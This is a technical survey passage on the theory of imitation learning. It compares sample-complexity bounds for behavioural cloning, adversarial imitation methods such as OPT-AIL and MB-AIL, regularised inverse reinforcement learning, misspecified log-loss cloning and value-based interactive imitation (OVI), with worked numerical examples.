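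2. Every action leaves the good state with probability of about 1 − γ. Detecting a difference of x in this probability takes about (1 − γ)/x² tries, or 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).
3. There are A actions to test, and an episode lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The learner thus needs on the order of A/((1 − γ)²ε²) episodes.

This problem is a linear MDP with d = 2 + 2A, so the lower bound is of order d/((1 − γ)²ε²). FRA-IL has the best possible dependence on ε, but its number of episodes is larger than the lower bound by a factor of d²H^(5/2), which is 40 million in the example.

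**Demonstrations.** Here the learner knows the transitions but must identify the good state from samples of the expert's behavior. The expert spends a fraction 1/2 + x of its time in that state, for a small x > 0. Choosing the wrong state loses about xW/(1 − γ), and detecting x takes about 1/x² samples. To keep the loss below ε, the learner therefore needs on the order of W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples, the same number as FRA-IL needs, up to logarithmic factors.

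Both bounds depend on the expert's actions being hidden. If the learner could see them, a single visit by the expert to the good state would solve the first problem without any environment episodes. In the second problem, the expert is deterministic, so cloning would reduce the dependence on accuracy to 1/ε. For stochastic experts, the 1/ε² remains even when the learner sees the actions, because the lower bound by Foster and colleagues applies to ordinary demonstrations, which include the actions.

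## Adversarial imitation with general function classes

In practice, adversarial methods use neural networks for the policy, the reward and the value functions. A network is not linear in a fixed set of features, and there is no feature matrix for computing the exploration bonuses of the previous section. Theorists therefore also prove bounds for arbitrary function classes. These bounds depend on the size of the class and the difficulty of exploration instead of the number of states.

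### What replaces the number of states

The size |R| of a reward class R is the number of functions in it, or its covering number if R is infinite. In the running example, a reward function for one step is 40 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state-action pair. Approximating each number to within ρ takes about 1/(2ρ) grid points, so log|R| is about 40 log(1/(2ρ)). Ignoring the logarithmic factor, log|R| is the number of free parameters, which is SA for a table and d for linear functions.

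Exploration can be hard even when the function class is small. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 buttons opens a door, and the class contains one function for each button. The class's log-size is only 6.9, but a learner may have to press 999 buttons, because each failure rules out only one function.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this difficulty. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each new input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on the new one. It is 999 for the buttons, of order SA for a table, and of order d, up to logarithmic factors, for linear functions.

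The generalized eluder coefficient applies the same idea to value functions. Suppose that in each episode k, the learner picks a function Q^k and takes the actions that Q^k ranks highest. The Bellman error of Q^k is the difference between Q^k_h(s, a) and r_h(s, a) + E[max Q^k_{h+1}(s', a')], where the maximum is over the next action a'. The coefficient is the smallest d for which, apart from smaller terms,

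total overestimate ≤ √(d · total squared Bellman error on earlier episodes).

The overestimate in one episode is the return Q^k predicts minus the actual return of its policy, and both totals are sums over all K episodes. If d is small, functions that fit the old data cannot keep overestimating the returns of new policies for long.

### Why a larger class can be worse

The learner cannot observe the Bellman error directly, because the error contains an average over next states and each visit shows only one of them. Suppose the first step earns no reward and leads with equal probability to state x, worth 1, or state y, worth 0. The first step is then worth 0.5. Every observed outcome differs from this value by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 even though the value function is correct.

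The usual remedy is to subtract the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same outcomes. In the long run, no constant predicts a fair coin with a squared error below 0.25, so the difference is zero for the correct prediction of 0.5.

This correction requires a class that contains the best prediction. The condition is called Bellman completeness. For every function Q_{h+1} in the class for step h + 1, the class for step h must contain its backup, r_h(s, a) + E[max Q_{h+1}(s', a')].

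Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, although it never destroys realizability. For example, classes that contain only the true values, 0.5 at the first step and 1 in x and 0 in y at the second, are complete. Suppose the second class gains a wrong function with value 1 in both x and y. Its backup is the constant 1, which the first class lacks. Since 0.5 is the only prediction in the first class, it is also the best one, so the estimated Bellman error at the first step is zero, while the true squared error is 0.25. Visits to y would eventually expose the wrong function, but the first-step estimate would still be misleading.

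Adding the constant 1 to the first class would restore completeness. In a longer task, each added function can require adding more at every earlier step, so switching to a larger network does not guarantee completeness. The condition is stricter in adversarial imitation because the value class must be complete under every candidate reward. Enlarging the reward class therefore makes the condition on the value class stricter too.

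### OPT-AIL: optimise the reward, then the values

The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues gave the first adversarial method with guarantees on both costs for general function classes. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL (optimization-based adversarial imitation learning), repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs its latest policy for one episode and adds the episode to its data.
2. It chooses a candidate reward r_k under which the demonstrations earn more than the learner's past episodes.
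3. It fits a value function to all the data under r_k, by minimising the estimated squared Bellman error minus λ times the return that the function predicts.
4. Its next policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state.

After K episodes, the learner returns one of its K policies at random. To analyse this policy, let G_k(r) be the expert's return minus the return of the k-th policy under reward r. The imitation gap is then the sum of two averages over the K episodes:

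gap = average of [G_k(r_true) − G_k(r_k)] + average of G_k(r_k).

The first average is small if the chosen rewards separate the expert from the learner about as well as the true reward does. The learner must choose r_k before the next policy exists, so this is an online optimisation problem. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that, on average, its choices do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, typically to within order 1/√K. If the reward class contains the true reward, the choices therefore do almost as well as the true reward on average, even though the learner doesn't know which reward that is.

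A statistical error remains because the learner estimates the expert's return by averaging over N demonstrations. At each step, the estimates for all candidate rewards are simultaneously accurate to about √(log|R|/N), where R is now the largest reward class at any step. Summing over H steps gives an error of H√(log|R|/N).

The second average measures how well the learner solves a reinforcement learning problem whose reward keeps changing. The λ term favours value functions that predict a high return, and this optimism makes the learner explore, as the bonus does in BRIG.

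In the proof, the estimated squared Bellman error is accurate to order H⁴L, where L = log(|R||Q|) and Q is the largest value class at any step. Values can be as large as H, so their squares contribute H². Another factor comes from adding up the log-sizes of H separate classes, and the last from adding up the errors at H steps. By the definition of d, the average overestimate is then of order √(dH⁴L/K). For a gap of ε under dense reward, OPT-AIL therefore needs, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

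H² log|R|/ε² demonstrations and H⁴ d log(|R||Q|)/ε² episodes.

The constants in the proof are 144 for the demonstrations and about 83,000 for the episodes, so these formulas are useful only for scaling.

In a linear MDP, OPT-AIL's bounds become H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² episodes, where d is now the number of features. With 20 features, a horizon of 100 and ε = 1, OPT-AIL needs the same 200,000 demonstrations as BRIG, but 4 trillion episodes instead of 800 billion. OPT-AIL has the smaller bound on episodes only when the number of features exceeds the horizon.

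Xu and colleagues conclude that OPT-AIL improves on behavioral cloning by a factor of H. They compare it with the cloning bound for policies that use a separate rule at each step, H³ log|Π|/ε². For stationary policies, this advantage disappears, and which method has the better guarantee depends on whether the reward class is smaller than the policy class.

### OPT-AIL with neural networks

The practical version of OPT-AIL takes gradient steps on separate networks for the reward, the values and the policy. It trains the reward on every past episode, including those from outdated policies. Earlier adversarial methods already did this because it worked. It is also reasonable from the online-learning view, since a standard no-regret algorithm minimises the sum of all past losses.

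The practical version omits the subtraction that removes random noise from the Bellman error. Instead, it compares the value network with a slowly updated copy of itself, as most deep reinforcement learning does. The theorem therefore does not cover the tested program, although transition noise should matter little in nearly deterministic simulations.

Xu and colleagues tested it on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark, with 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations and five random seeds. After 500,000 interactions, it matched or exceeded the earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks and did much better than cloning. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's level on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. They did not compare it with MB-TAIL or OGAIL, whose exploration bonuses are hard to compute with neural networks.

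### MB-AIL: plan in a learned model

The 2025 algorithm by Li and colleagues, MB-AIL (model-based adversarial imitation learning), updates the reward in much the same way but learns the transitions instead of fitting value functions to their own backups. It requires a class P of transition models that contains the true one, and it does not need Bellman completeness. In each episode:

1. The learner computes how probable each model in P makes all the transitions observed so far, and keeps the models whose log-likelihood is close to the best.
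2. It searches over all policies and all remaining models for the pair with the highest predicted return under the current reward.
3. It runs that policy for one episode.

The search in the second step is usually intractable, so the practical version trains seven neural network models, simulates an episode in each, and trains the policy on the episode with the highest value.

For a total reward of at most 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, MB-AIL needs on the order of

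σ_E² log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε demonstrations.

Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward under the least favourable candidate reward. The number of episodes has the leading term

σ_max² (d_E log|P| + log|R|)/ε²,

where σ_max² is the largest such variance for any policy the learner might choose, and d_E is the eluder dimension of the distances between candidate models and the true one.

The bound does not depend on the horizon because of how the variance accumulates. At each step, model error changes the predicted return by roughly the spread in value across the possible next states, multiplied by the Hellinger distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products is at most the square root of the summed squared spreads times the square root of the summed squared distances.

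- Over one episode, the squared spreads add up to at most the variance of the total reward, because each step resolves only part of the uncertainty about the total.
- Over all K episodes, the squared distances add up to about d_E log|P|, because the likelihood test eliminates models that predict badly.

The total error is therefore about σ_max √(K d_E log|P|), and dividing by K gives an average of σ_max √(d_E log|P|/K).

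If the expert, the candidate policies and all candidate models are deterministic, both variances are zero. The number of demonstrations needed falls to log|R|/ε, or 4,000 instead of 400,000 in the running example with a target of 0.01. The number of episodes still contains a 1/ε² term because the reward is optimised online.

### Randomness in the expert and in the environment

Unlike the variance in the bound for log-loss cloning, σ_E² also includes randomness in the environment, so it can be positive even when the expert is deterministic. For a deterministic expert in a random environment, cloning needs log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL needs σ_E² log|R|/ε². Li and colleagues explain that cloning only has to match the expert's actions, whereas an adversarial method must estimate how often the expert visits each state, which depends partly on chance.

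Adversarial imitation does better than cloning when the reward class is much smaller than the policy class. If there is only one candidate reward, the learner already knows the reward and needs no demonstrations. Cloning does better when the expert follows a simple deterministic rule in a complicated environment.

Li and colleagues tested the first claim by varying the size of the networks on Walker2d. Halving the reward network's width from 256 to 128 units lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while reducing the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 lowered it to 705. They take this as evidence that the reward class can be much simpler than the policy class. But their cloning baseline scored 2,697 on the same task using a two-layer network with 256 units. A network of that size can therefore represent a much better policy than the one that scored 705, which suggests that optimisation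 caused at least part of the drop.

A second test used a 9 × 9 grid with one demonstration and an action that sometimes moved the learner in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues forced neighbouring squares to share a reward, which reduced the number of separate reward regions from 81 to 9. Online imitation did about as well as cloning with 81 regions and clearly better with fewer. The test used a simplified learner that received a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration. Sharing rewards also spreads this reward to squares near the expert's path, so the improvement may come partly from more frequent rewards.

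In the main experiments, with 64 demonstrations and three seeds, MB-AIL and OPT-AIL scored similarly on two of the three tasks. The last two columns show roughly how many environment steps each method needed to reach its best performance.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
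| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL used about 25% to 40% as many steps. These counts exclude simulated steps inside the learned models, which take computing time but no interaction with the environment.

### A lower bound that fades with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to learners that interact with the environment. In their problem, only the first action affects where the learner goes. This action is a list of plus and minus signs, and each sign that matches a hidden list slightly raises the chance of reaching a state that gives reward. A second hidden list determines which later actions give the most reward. The expert's actions match both lists more often than random actions would.

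If a learner achieves a gap of ε with probability at least one half on every problem of this kind, the theorem requires, apart from constants,

N ≥ σ_max²/ε² and K ≥ σ_max² log²|P| · e^(−N)/ε².

With very few demonstrations, the second bound matches the leading term for MB-AIL if d_E is of order log|P|, as it is for linear models. Li and colleagues therefore say that MB-AIL uses interaction optimally when demonstrations are limited.

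The factor e^(−N) appears because the first action in each demonstration gives partial information about the hidden list. For σ_max² = 1/4, log|P| = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound on K, ignoring constants, is 1 million episodes at N = 0, about 6,700 at N = 5 and 45 at N = 10. It is below one episode from N = 14 onwards.

But for the same accuracy, the first bound requires 2,500 demonstrations. With that many, e^(−N) is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on K is vacuous. The two bounds come from different versions of the problem, one where the transitions are hard to learn and one where the expert's later actions are hard to learn. A learner that must handle both versions needs so many demonstrations that the theorem no longer shows that it needs any meaningful interaction. The optimality claim therefore holds only for the version with hard-to-learn transitions, and only with a few demonstrations.

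Two details of the proof also need correcting. Its last step squares an expression containing e^(−N), so the argument gives e^(−2N), which decays even faster. The constant in the bound on N is negative because the proof sets the error probability to one half. Requiring an error probability below about 0.3 would fix this. Foster and colleagues had already proved a bound of the same order.

If the expert's actions are hidden, Moulin and colleagues' lower bound on the number of episodes holds for any number of demonstrations, so more demonstrations cannot remove the need for interaction.

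It is also unresolved whether the number of demonstrations must include the factor log|R|. MB-AIL needs σ_E² log|R|/ε², while the lower bound is of order σ_E²/ε², a difference of a factor of about 40 in the running example. The full theorem has another term, σ_max² log²|R|, but the theorem's restriction on ε keeps this term at most of order σ_max²/ε². Li and colleagues suspect that the log|R| factor will be hard to remove, since the upper and lower bounds for cloning stochastic experts differ by log|Π| in the same way.

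### Faster rates for regularised objectives

Two papers from 2026 replace 1/ε² with 1/ε, even for stochastic experts, by changing the measure of success. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a learner that can plan in the environment and looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The objective is the return plus β times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The best policy for a given reward then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q includes the entropy bonus for later steps.

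Success is measured here by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution over episodes and the learned policy's. This is the average of log(P^π_E(τ)/P^π(τ)) over the expert's episodes, where P^π(τ) is the probability of episode τ under policy π. If the reward is linear in known features, the learned policy's divergence exceeds the smallest one achievable with the reward class by at most order 1/N.

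The KL divergence can fall like 1/N while the imitation gap falls like 1/√N, because the divergence, like the squared Hellinger distance, grows with the square of small errors in the action probabilities. In the earlier example of a single decision, the expert takes each of two actions with probability 50%, and the learner takes them with probabilities 51% and 49%. The divergence is then about 0.0002. If the action that the learner takes too rarely earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the gap is 0.01.

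Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in a deterministic environment, their min-max problem is equivalent to cloning by maximum likelihood over the policies that the reward class can produce. In a random environment, the two objectives differ on a finite dataset by a term that measures how lucky the next states in the demonstrations were and averages to zero over many datasets. The min-max problem is easier to solve because it remains convex, whereas the likelihood problem is generally not convex.

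Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain the faster rate in both demonstrations and episodes, without known transitions and for general function classes. They change the objective in two ways:

- The learner pays τ times the KL divergence between its policy and a fixed reference policy, which can be uniform or come from cloning.
- The candidate reward pays a penalty of α/2 times its average square, taken over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs.

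The algorithm fits value functions backwards from the last step, adding a bonus for uncertain actions. It computes the new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probabilities by exp(Q/τ) and rescaling them. After each episode, it adjusts the reward with a gradual online update. For fixed α and τ, the error in the regularised objective is of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the horizon and the function classes.

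This error, the saddle-point gap, is how much a better choice of reward could still gain against the learner's policies, plus how much a better choice of policy could still gain against the learner's rewards. A small saddle-point gap does not imply an equally small imitation gap, for two reasons that the single decision again illustrates.

The penalty on rewards hides small differences. With a choice of 51% against 49%, the most effective candidate reward has a size of only 0.02/α, and its penalised advantage is about 0.0002/α. Like the KL divergence, this advantage scales with the square of the error in the frequencies. Reducing α weakens the penalty, which can hide a difference of up to about α/2, but it also magnifies the statistical error, which is of order 1/(αN) here. The best compromise is an α of order 1/√N, which gives a total error of order 1/√N again.

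The penalty on policies can also make the exact solution of the regularised problem differ from the expert's policy. Suppose the expert always takes the first of two actions, the reference policy is uniform, τ = 0.25, α = 1, and the mixture gives equal weight to expert and learner. If every reward between −1 and 1 is a candidate, the policy that solves the regularised problem exactly takes the wrong action about 4% of the time. More data cannot remove this error, though a smaller τ or a better reference policy would.

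Zhou and colleagues therefore say that their result complements the lower bounds for ordinary imitation rather than contradicting them. It applies directly to people who want the regularised solution itself, for example because they prefer a policy close to a trusted reference.

### Tabular and general bounds on one scale

The table compares bounds on the ordinary imitation gap when the total reward is at most 1. The last two columns use the running example with a target of 0.01, which corresponds to the earlier target of 1 under dense reward. They omit constants and logarithms and treat the tabular case as a general class with one parameter per entry. They also set all variances to 1, although the variance of a total reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. For log-loss cloning, the lower figure is for stationary policies and the higher one is for policies with a separate rule at each step.

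| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Episodes | Demonstrations, example | Episodes, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular cloning | Deterministic | HS/ε | None | 200,000 | None |
| MB-TAIL | Deterministic | √H·S/ε | HS²A/ε² | 20,000 | 800 million |
| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | log\|Π\|/ε | None | 1,400 to 140,000 | None |
| Log-loss cloning | Any | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² | None | 140,000 to 14 million | None |
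| OPT-AIL | Any | log\|R\|/ε² | H²d log(\|R\|\|Q\|)/ε² | 400,000 | 16 trillion |
| MB-AIL | Any | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² | σ_max² d_E log\|P\|/ε² | 400,000 | 320 million |

The entries for tabular cloning, MB-TAIL and OPT-AIL come from substituting into dense-reward theorems, so they assume the reward is spread evenly over the steps.

OPT-AIL and MB-AIL need 20 times as many demonstrations as MB-TAIL here because they estimate the expert's whole return under every candidate reward, so random variation in the recorded states adds to their error. MB-TAIL has to count only what happens after an episode leaves those states. The gap grows as the target error shrinks, from a factor of 2 at 0.1 to a factor of 200 at 0.001. Xu and colleagues name the faster tabular rate as a goal for general function classes. The linear version of Mimic-MD suggests that reaching it will need further assumptions about which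 states the expert visits.

The general bounds also depend heavily on structural assumptions. OPT-AIL's bound on episodes is 20,000 times MB-TAIL's for the same tabular problem, because its proof uses only completeness and the generalized eluder coefficient. MB-AIL's bound is lower than MB-TAIL's, but it assumes that transitions and rewards are the same at every step. If they could vary, the state would have to include the step number. The reward class would then have 4,000 parameters instead of 40, and the formulas would give 40 million demonstrations and 3.2 trillion episodes. As with cloning, the bound is horizon-free only if the function classes do not grow with the horizon.

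It is unclear how much of the remaining difference reflects real difficulty. No lower bound shows that the dependence on log|R| must scale as 1/ε², or that OPT-AIL's factor of H² in the number of episodes is necessary. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that earlier theory starts from random policies and rewards, while practitioners often combine adversarial training with cloning to reduce interaction. It analyses how pretraining the reward as well can help. The earlier bounds may therefore overstate the interaction that a pretrained learner needs.

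## What the model class must contain, and how interaction changes it

Most of the bounds so far assume that the policy class contains the expert. This assumption probably fails when a small language model is trained to copy a much larger one, or when a robot imitates a person who can see things its camera misses. More demonstrations cannot remove this problem, called misspecification, because even the best policy in the class differs from the expert. The learner can also end up with a policy much worse than the best one in the class, and this extra loss may grow with the horizon.

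### Two ways to measure the mismatch

Foster and colleagues show that the role of the horizon depends on how the mismatch is measured. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the total reward is at most R. If the best candidate has a per-step error rate of ε_apx on the expert's states, then cloning by minimising the number of mistakes has a gap of order

RH · ( log(|Π|/δ)/N + ε_apx ),

which is tight in general. The second term remains however many demonstrations the learner has.

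The other measure is the chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution over whole episodes and the candidate's:

χ² = Σ P^π_E(τ)²/P^π(τ) − 1, summed over all episodes τ.

If some candidate has a divergence of at most ε_apx, log-loss cloning has a gap of order R(log(|Π|/δ)/N + ε_apx), without the factor H.

This second condition is much stricter, and ε_apx can itself grow with the horizon. If a candidate gives a deterministic expert's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, then log(1 + χ²), the quantity in the full theorem, is about 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. If the candidate gives the expert's action a probability of zero in even one episode in a million, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless.

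### How log loss can reject the best candidate

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the squared Hellinger distance D², which stays small if the mismatch is rare. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(π, π_E) ≤ C · (smallest D² of any candidate) + an error that vanishes as N grows.

The approximation factor C compares the learned policy's distance from the expert with the best candidate's. Since the learned policy's distance bounds the imitation gap, a factor of H in C can multiply the gap by H for deterministic experts and by √H for stochastic ones.

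A small example shows how log loss can introduce this factor. Suppose one episode in 1,000 starts in a rare state, the horizon is 100, and the expert is deterministic. The class has two candidates:

- Candidate A matches the expert in common episodes, but in rare ones it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.1 at each step.
- Candidate B matches the expert everywhere except at the first step of common episodes, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.8.

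A deviates from the expert in 0.1% of episodes and B in 20%. Each episode in which A deviates adds 100 · log 10 = 230 to A's log loss, so A's loss averages 0.230 over all episodes, while B's averages 0.223. With enough demonstrations, minimizing log loss therefore selects B, although B's squared distance from the expert is about 100 times A's. At a horizon of 50, A's average loss would be 0.115, and A would be selected instead.

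Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the damage is limited if the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times any candidate's (W = 10 in the example). With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning then satisfies

D²(π, π_E) ≤ order of [log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ)]/N + (H log W/δ) · (smallest D²).

The factor 1/δ reflects the chance of an unlucky dataset. In the example with 100 demonstrations, A usually has the lower loss, but about one dataset in ten contains a rare episode. That episode adds 230 to A's loss, while B's total loss is about 22. For plain log loss, this factor is unavoidable unless the statistical error can grow with H.

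Cross-validation removes the factor 1/δ. The learner trains separate policies on different parts of the data, then chooses among them by applying a more robust test to the remaining demonstrations. If the learner can see the expert's action probabilities, as is often possible in distillation, it can also avoid the dependence on W by mixing a tiny share of the expert's policy into every candidate before computing the loss. No candidate can then assign an observed action a probability far too low.

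### Why a better guarantee is hard to compute

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the factor of H altogether. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a method from robust statistics. It compares a candidate with a rival by giving each demonstration the score

(√(P'/P) − 1)/(√(P'/P) + 1),

where P and P' are the episode's probabilities under the candidate and the rival. The learner adds up the scores and chooses the candidate whose worst total against any rival is lowest. A score always lies between −1 and 1, so a single strange episode cannot dominate. In the example, rare episodes cost A at most 0.001 on average, while common ones favour A by about 0.056 each. A therefore wins at any horizon.

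In general, the ρ-estimator has a constant C and a statistical error of order log(|Π|/δ)/N, the same as when the class contains the expert. But its score depends on the product of all the action probabilities in an episode and does not split into a sum over steps, as log loss does. The learner must also search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large classes.

A method that fits the steps one after another cannot reach a constant C. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class without parameter sharing on which every such method has a C of at least order H for some expert, even if it is given the expert's exact policy at all the steps it has reached so far. This includes methods that minimise a separate loss at each step, and Forward, an interactive method that learns the steps in order. The best candidate's squared distance here is only 2^(−H), though. At a horizon of 100, H times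 this distance is still less than 10⁻²⁸, so the theorem establishes the factor of H but doesn't show that it causes a practically important loss.

To study whether any fast algorithm could do better, they consider linear softmax policies for generating text. If the class contains the expert, log loss learns these policies in polynomial time. Under misspecification, the problem can be as hard as learning parities with noise, where the task is to find a hidden set of bits from examples that reveal whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones, with some answers flipped. Cryptographers believe this is intractable. If a strong version of that belief is true, and the number of features is at least H, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee

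C ≤ e^((log H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0.

This rules out a C that is constant or grows like a power of log H, but C = √H remains possible. It does not apply to learners that see the expert's action probabilities.

Some improvement is possible if the vocabulary has only two tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks of K tokens and apply a relaxed form of the ρ-estimator to each block as a unit. Each block has a constant approximation factor, so C is of order H/K over all H/K blocks. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K, but both the running time and the number of demonstrations in their bound grow exponentially with K.

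| Method | Approximation factor C | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H log W/δ | W must be finite |
| Log loss with cross-validation | H log W | W must be finite |
| Log loss smoothed with the expert's policy | H log(HN)/δ | Needs the expert's action probabilities |
| Blocks of K tokens | H/K | Linear models with two tokens; cost is exponential in K |
| ρ-estimator | Constant | Impractical for large classes |

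### Repairing mistakes instead of avoiding them

Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods that do not learn one step at a time can avoid the factor of H. There is some evidence that interaction helps under misspecification. According to Viano and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Gai and colleagues proves that offline learners in this setting depend on how well the expert's data cover the relevant states, while online distillation can avoid this dependence if the expert's preferences are suitably aligned with the reward.

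Queries can also help when the class contains the expert but is very large. Suppose an episode lasts two steps and starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states. In each starting state the expert takes one of two actions, and its choices follow no pattern across the states. The expert's action leads to a state g and the other action leads to a state b. In both g and b, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the expert knows which action earns the reward.

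After 693 demonstrations, about half the starting states are still missing from the data. In those states an offline learner guesses and ends up in b half the time. No demonstration visits b, so the learner has to guess there too. On average it loses an eighth of the reward.

A learner that can query the expert visits both g and b within ten episodes with probability about 99.8%. Once it has queried the expert in both states, it earns the full reward from any starting state, without having learned what the expert does at the first step.

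Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an expert whose first action is random, with complicated probabilities. For a class whose log-size is of order M, DAgger needs only about log(1/δ) episodes to reach a gap of zero with probability 1 − δ. Any offline learner that must return a policy from the class needs on the order of M demonstrations to reach a small constant gap. Foster and colleagues expect the result to hold without that restriction. The benefit does not depend on a long horizon, since H is only 2.

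In a related two-step problem, even an interactive learner restricted to the policy class needs on the order of M episodes if it observes only the expert's actions. If it also observes the expert's Q values in the states it visits, about log(1/δ) episodes suffice. Adding Q values to recorded demonstrations does not help, because the demonstrations still don't include the relevant states.

### Learning values instead of actions

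In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano and colleagues show that an interactive learner can use the expert's value function without observing any values. They assume value realizability, meaning that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's Q function. The learner does not need a policy class that contains the expert.

In the two-step example, the expert might follow any of 2^1002 deterministic policies, with one binary choice in each starting state and in g and b. Both first actions have a value of 1, because the expert can earn the full reward from either g or b. The value function therefore depends only on which actions are right in g and b, so four value functions cover every possibility. The log-size of this class is 1.4, compared with 695 for the class of policies.

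Viano and colleagues give another example in which the learner sees n bits of irrelevant background, like a television playing in view of a robot's camera. The expert uses a complicated function of these bits to choose between two equally good actions, and never takes a third, bad action. A policy class that can represent every such expert needs a log-size of at least 2^n − n − 1 bits, which is more than a million for n = 20. A value class with two parameters is enough, and takes about 16 bits at a precision of 0.01. However, the example only concerns representation. The experts are suboptimal, since always taking one fixed action would earn twice their return.

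If the expert is optimal in every state, a learner can turn any policy class containing the expert into a value class no larger than the original. It replaces each policy with a function that gives the maximum value to every action the policy might take and zero to all others. The new class may not contain the expert's true Q function, but the guarantee of Viano and colleagues still holds.

This conversion can fail badly when the expert is suboptimal. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 per step, the other earns 0, and the expert takes the first 90% of the time. The converted function gives both actions the same value, so a learner that acts only on these values chooses them equally often and earns 0.4H less than the expert.

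### How OVI works

The algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the first. At step h it does the following:

1. It runs the policies already learned for steps 1 to h − 1 many times, and each time asks the expert what to do in the state reached at step h.
2. It starts with a policy for step h that chooses every action equally often.
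3. It finds the function in 𝒬 under which the expert's answers are worth the most compared with the current policy's actions.
4. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η · Q), where Q is that function's value for the action and η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. After K repetitions of steps 3 and 4, it averages the K policies and moves on to step h + 1.

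The imitation gap is the expert's advantage over the learner on the states the learner visits, measured by the expert's Q function, by the performance difference lemma. The learner does not know this Q function, but 𝒬 contains it, so a policy with a small disadvantage relative to the expert under every function in 𝒬 also has a small imitation gap.

OVI learns the policy for one step at a time. The states reached at step h depend only on the policies for earlier steps, so they do not change while OVI improves the policy for step h. If OVI updated the policies for all steps together, every update would change the states on which it needed the expert's answers.

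With R as the largest possible total reward, OVI needs

H⁵R⁴ log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴ expert answers,

up to logarithmic factors. Each answer takes one episode. The high power of ε has two causes. To bring the loss at each step below ε/H, OVI needs about K = H²R² log A/ε² updates. The resulting policies depend on up to K functions from 𝒬, so the number of possible policies has a log-size of about K log|𝒬|. Estimating the advantage accurately for all of them takes about H²R²K log|𝒬|/ε² answers per step, and multiplying by H steps gives the bound.

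Viano and colleagues also describe three ways to improve the dependence on ε:

| Version | Expert answers | Episodes | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVI | H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ | H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ | None beyond value realizability |
| OVI, convex class | H³R²/ε² | H³R²/ε² | Any average of two functions in 𝒬 must also be in 𝒬 |
| OVI+ | H³R²/ε² | H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ | Needs many more episodes than answers |
| Q-OVI | H³R²/ε² | Order 1/ε² | Must list the value functions one by one |

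The table omits factors for the number of actions and the size of 𝒬. OVI+ reuses the expert's answers for all K updates but runs new episodes to evaluate each new policy. Q-OVI reverses the roles of the policy and the value function, so the value function changes gradually and the policy is the best response to it. Q-OVI is impractical for neural networks because it needs an explicit list of candidates.

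These bounds are very large. In the running example, with dense rewards, a target gap of 1 and a value class with 40 parameters per step, OVI's formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ expert answers, compared with 140,000 for DAgger if mistakes are easy to correct. OVI's advantage is that its bound does not depend on log|Π|, which can be exponentially larger than log|𝒬|. It is not known whether value-based imitation can also have a nearly horizon-free bound.

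### Value functions are not enough offline

Viano and colleagues prove that OVI's guarantee depends on interaction. They construct a family of two-step problems with on the order of X states and only two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. Every offline learner needs at least on the order of X/ε demonstrations on some problem in the family, even though the expert is optimal and the transitions are deterministic.

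In the earlier two-step example, a learner cannot tell from the value function which first action the expert would take, or from the demonstrations what to do in b. An offline learner can avoid b only by memorising the expert's action in each starting state. If most starting states are rare, this takes even more demonstrations.

A stronger result applies to learners that choose actions only by their values under functions in 𝒬. Its example has three states, which we can picture as a starting state followed by g or b. Both first actions have the same value, so the learner takes each half the time. In b it guesses wrong half the time, so it loses a quarter of the reward however many demonstrations it has. Ordinary cloning would solve this problem after one demonstration by copying the expert's first action.

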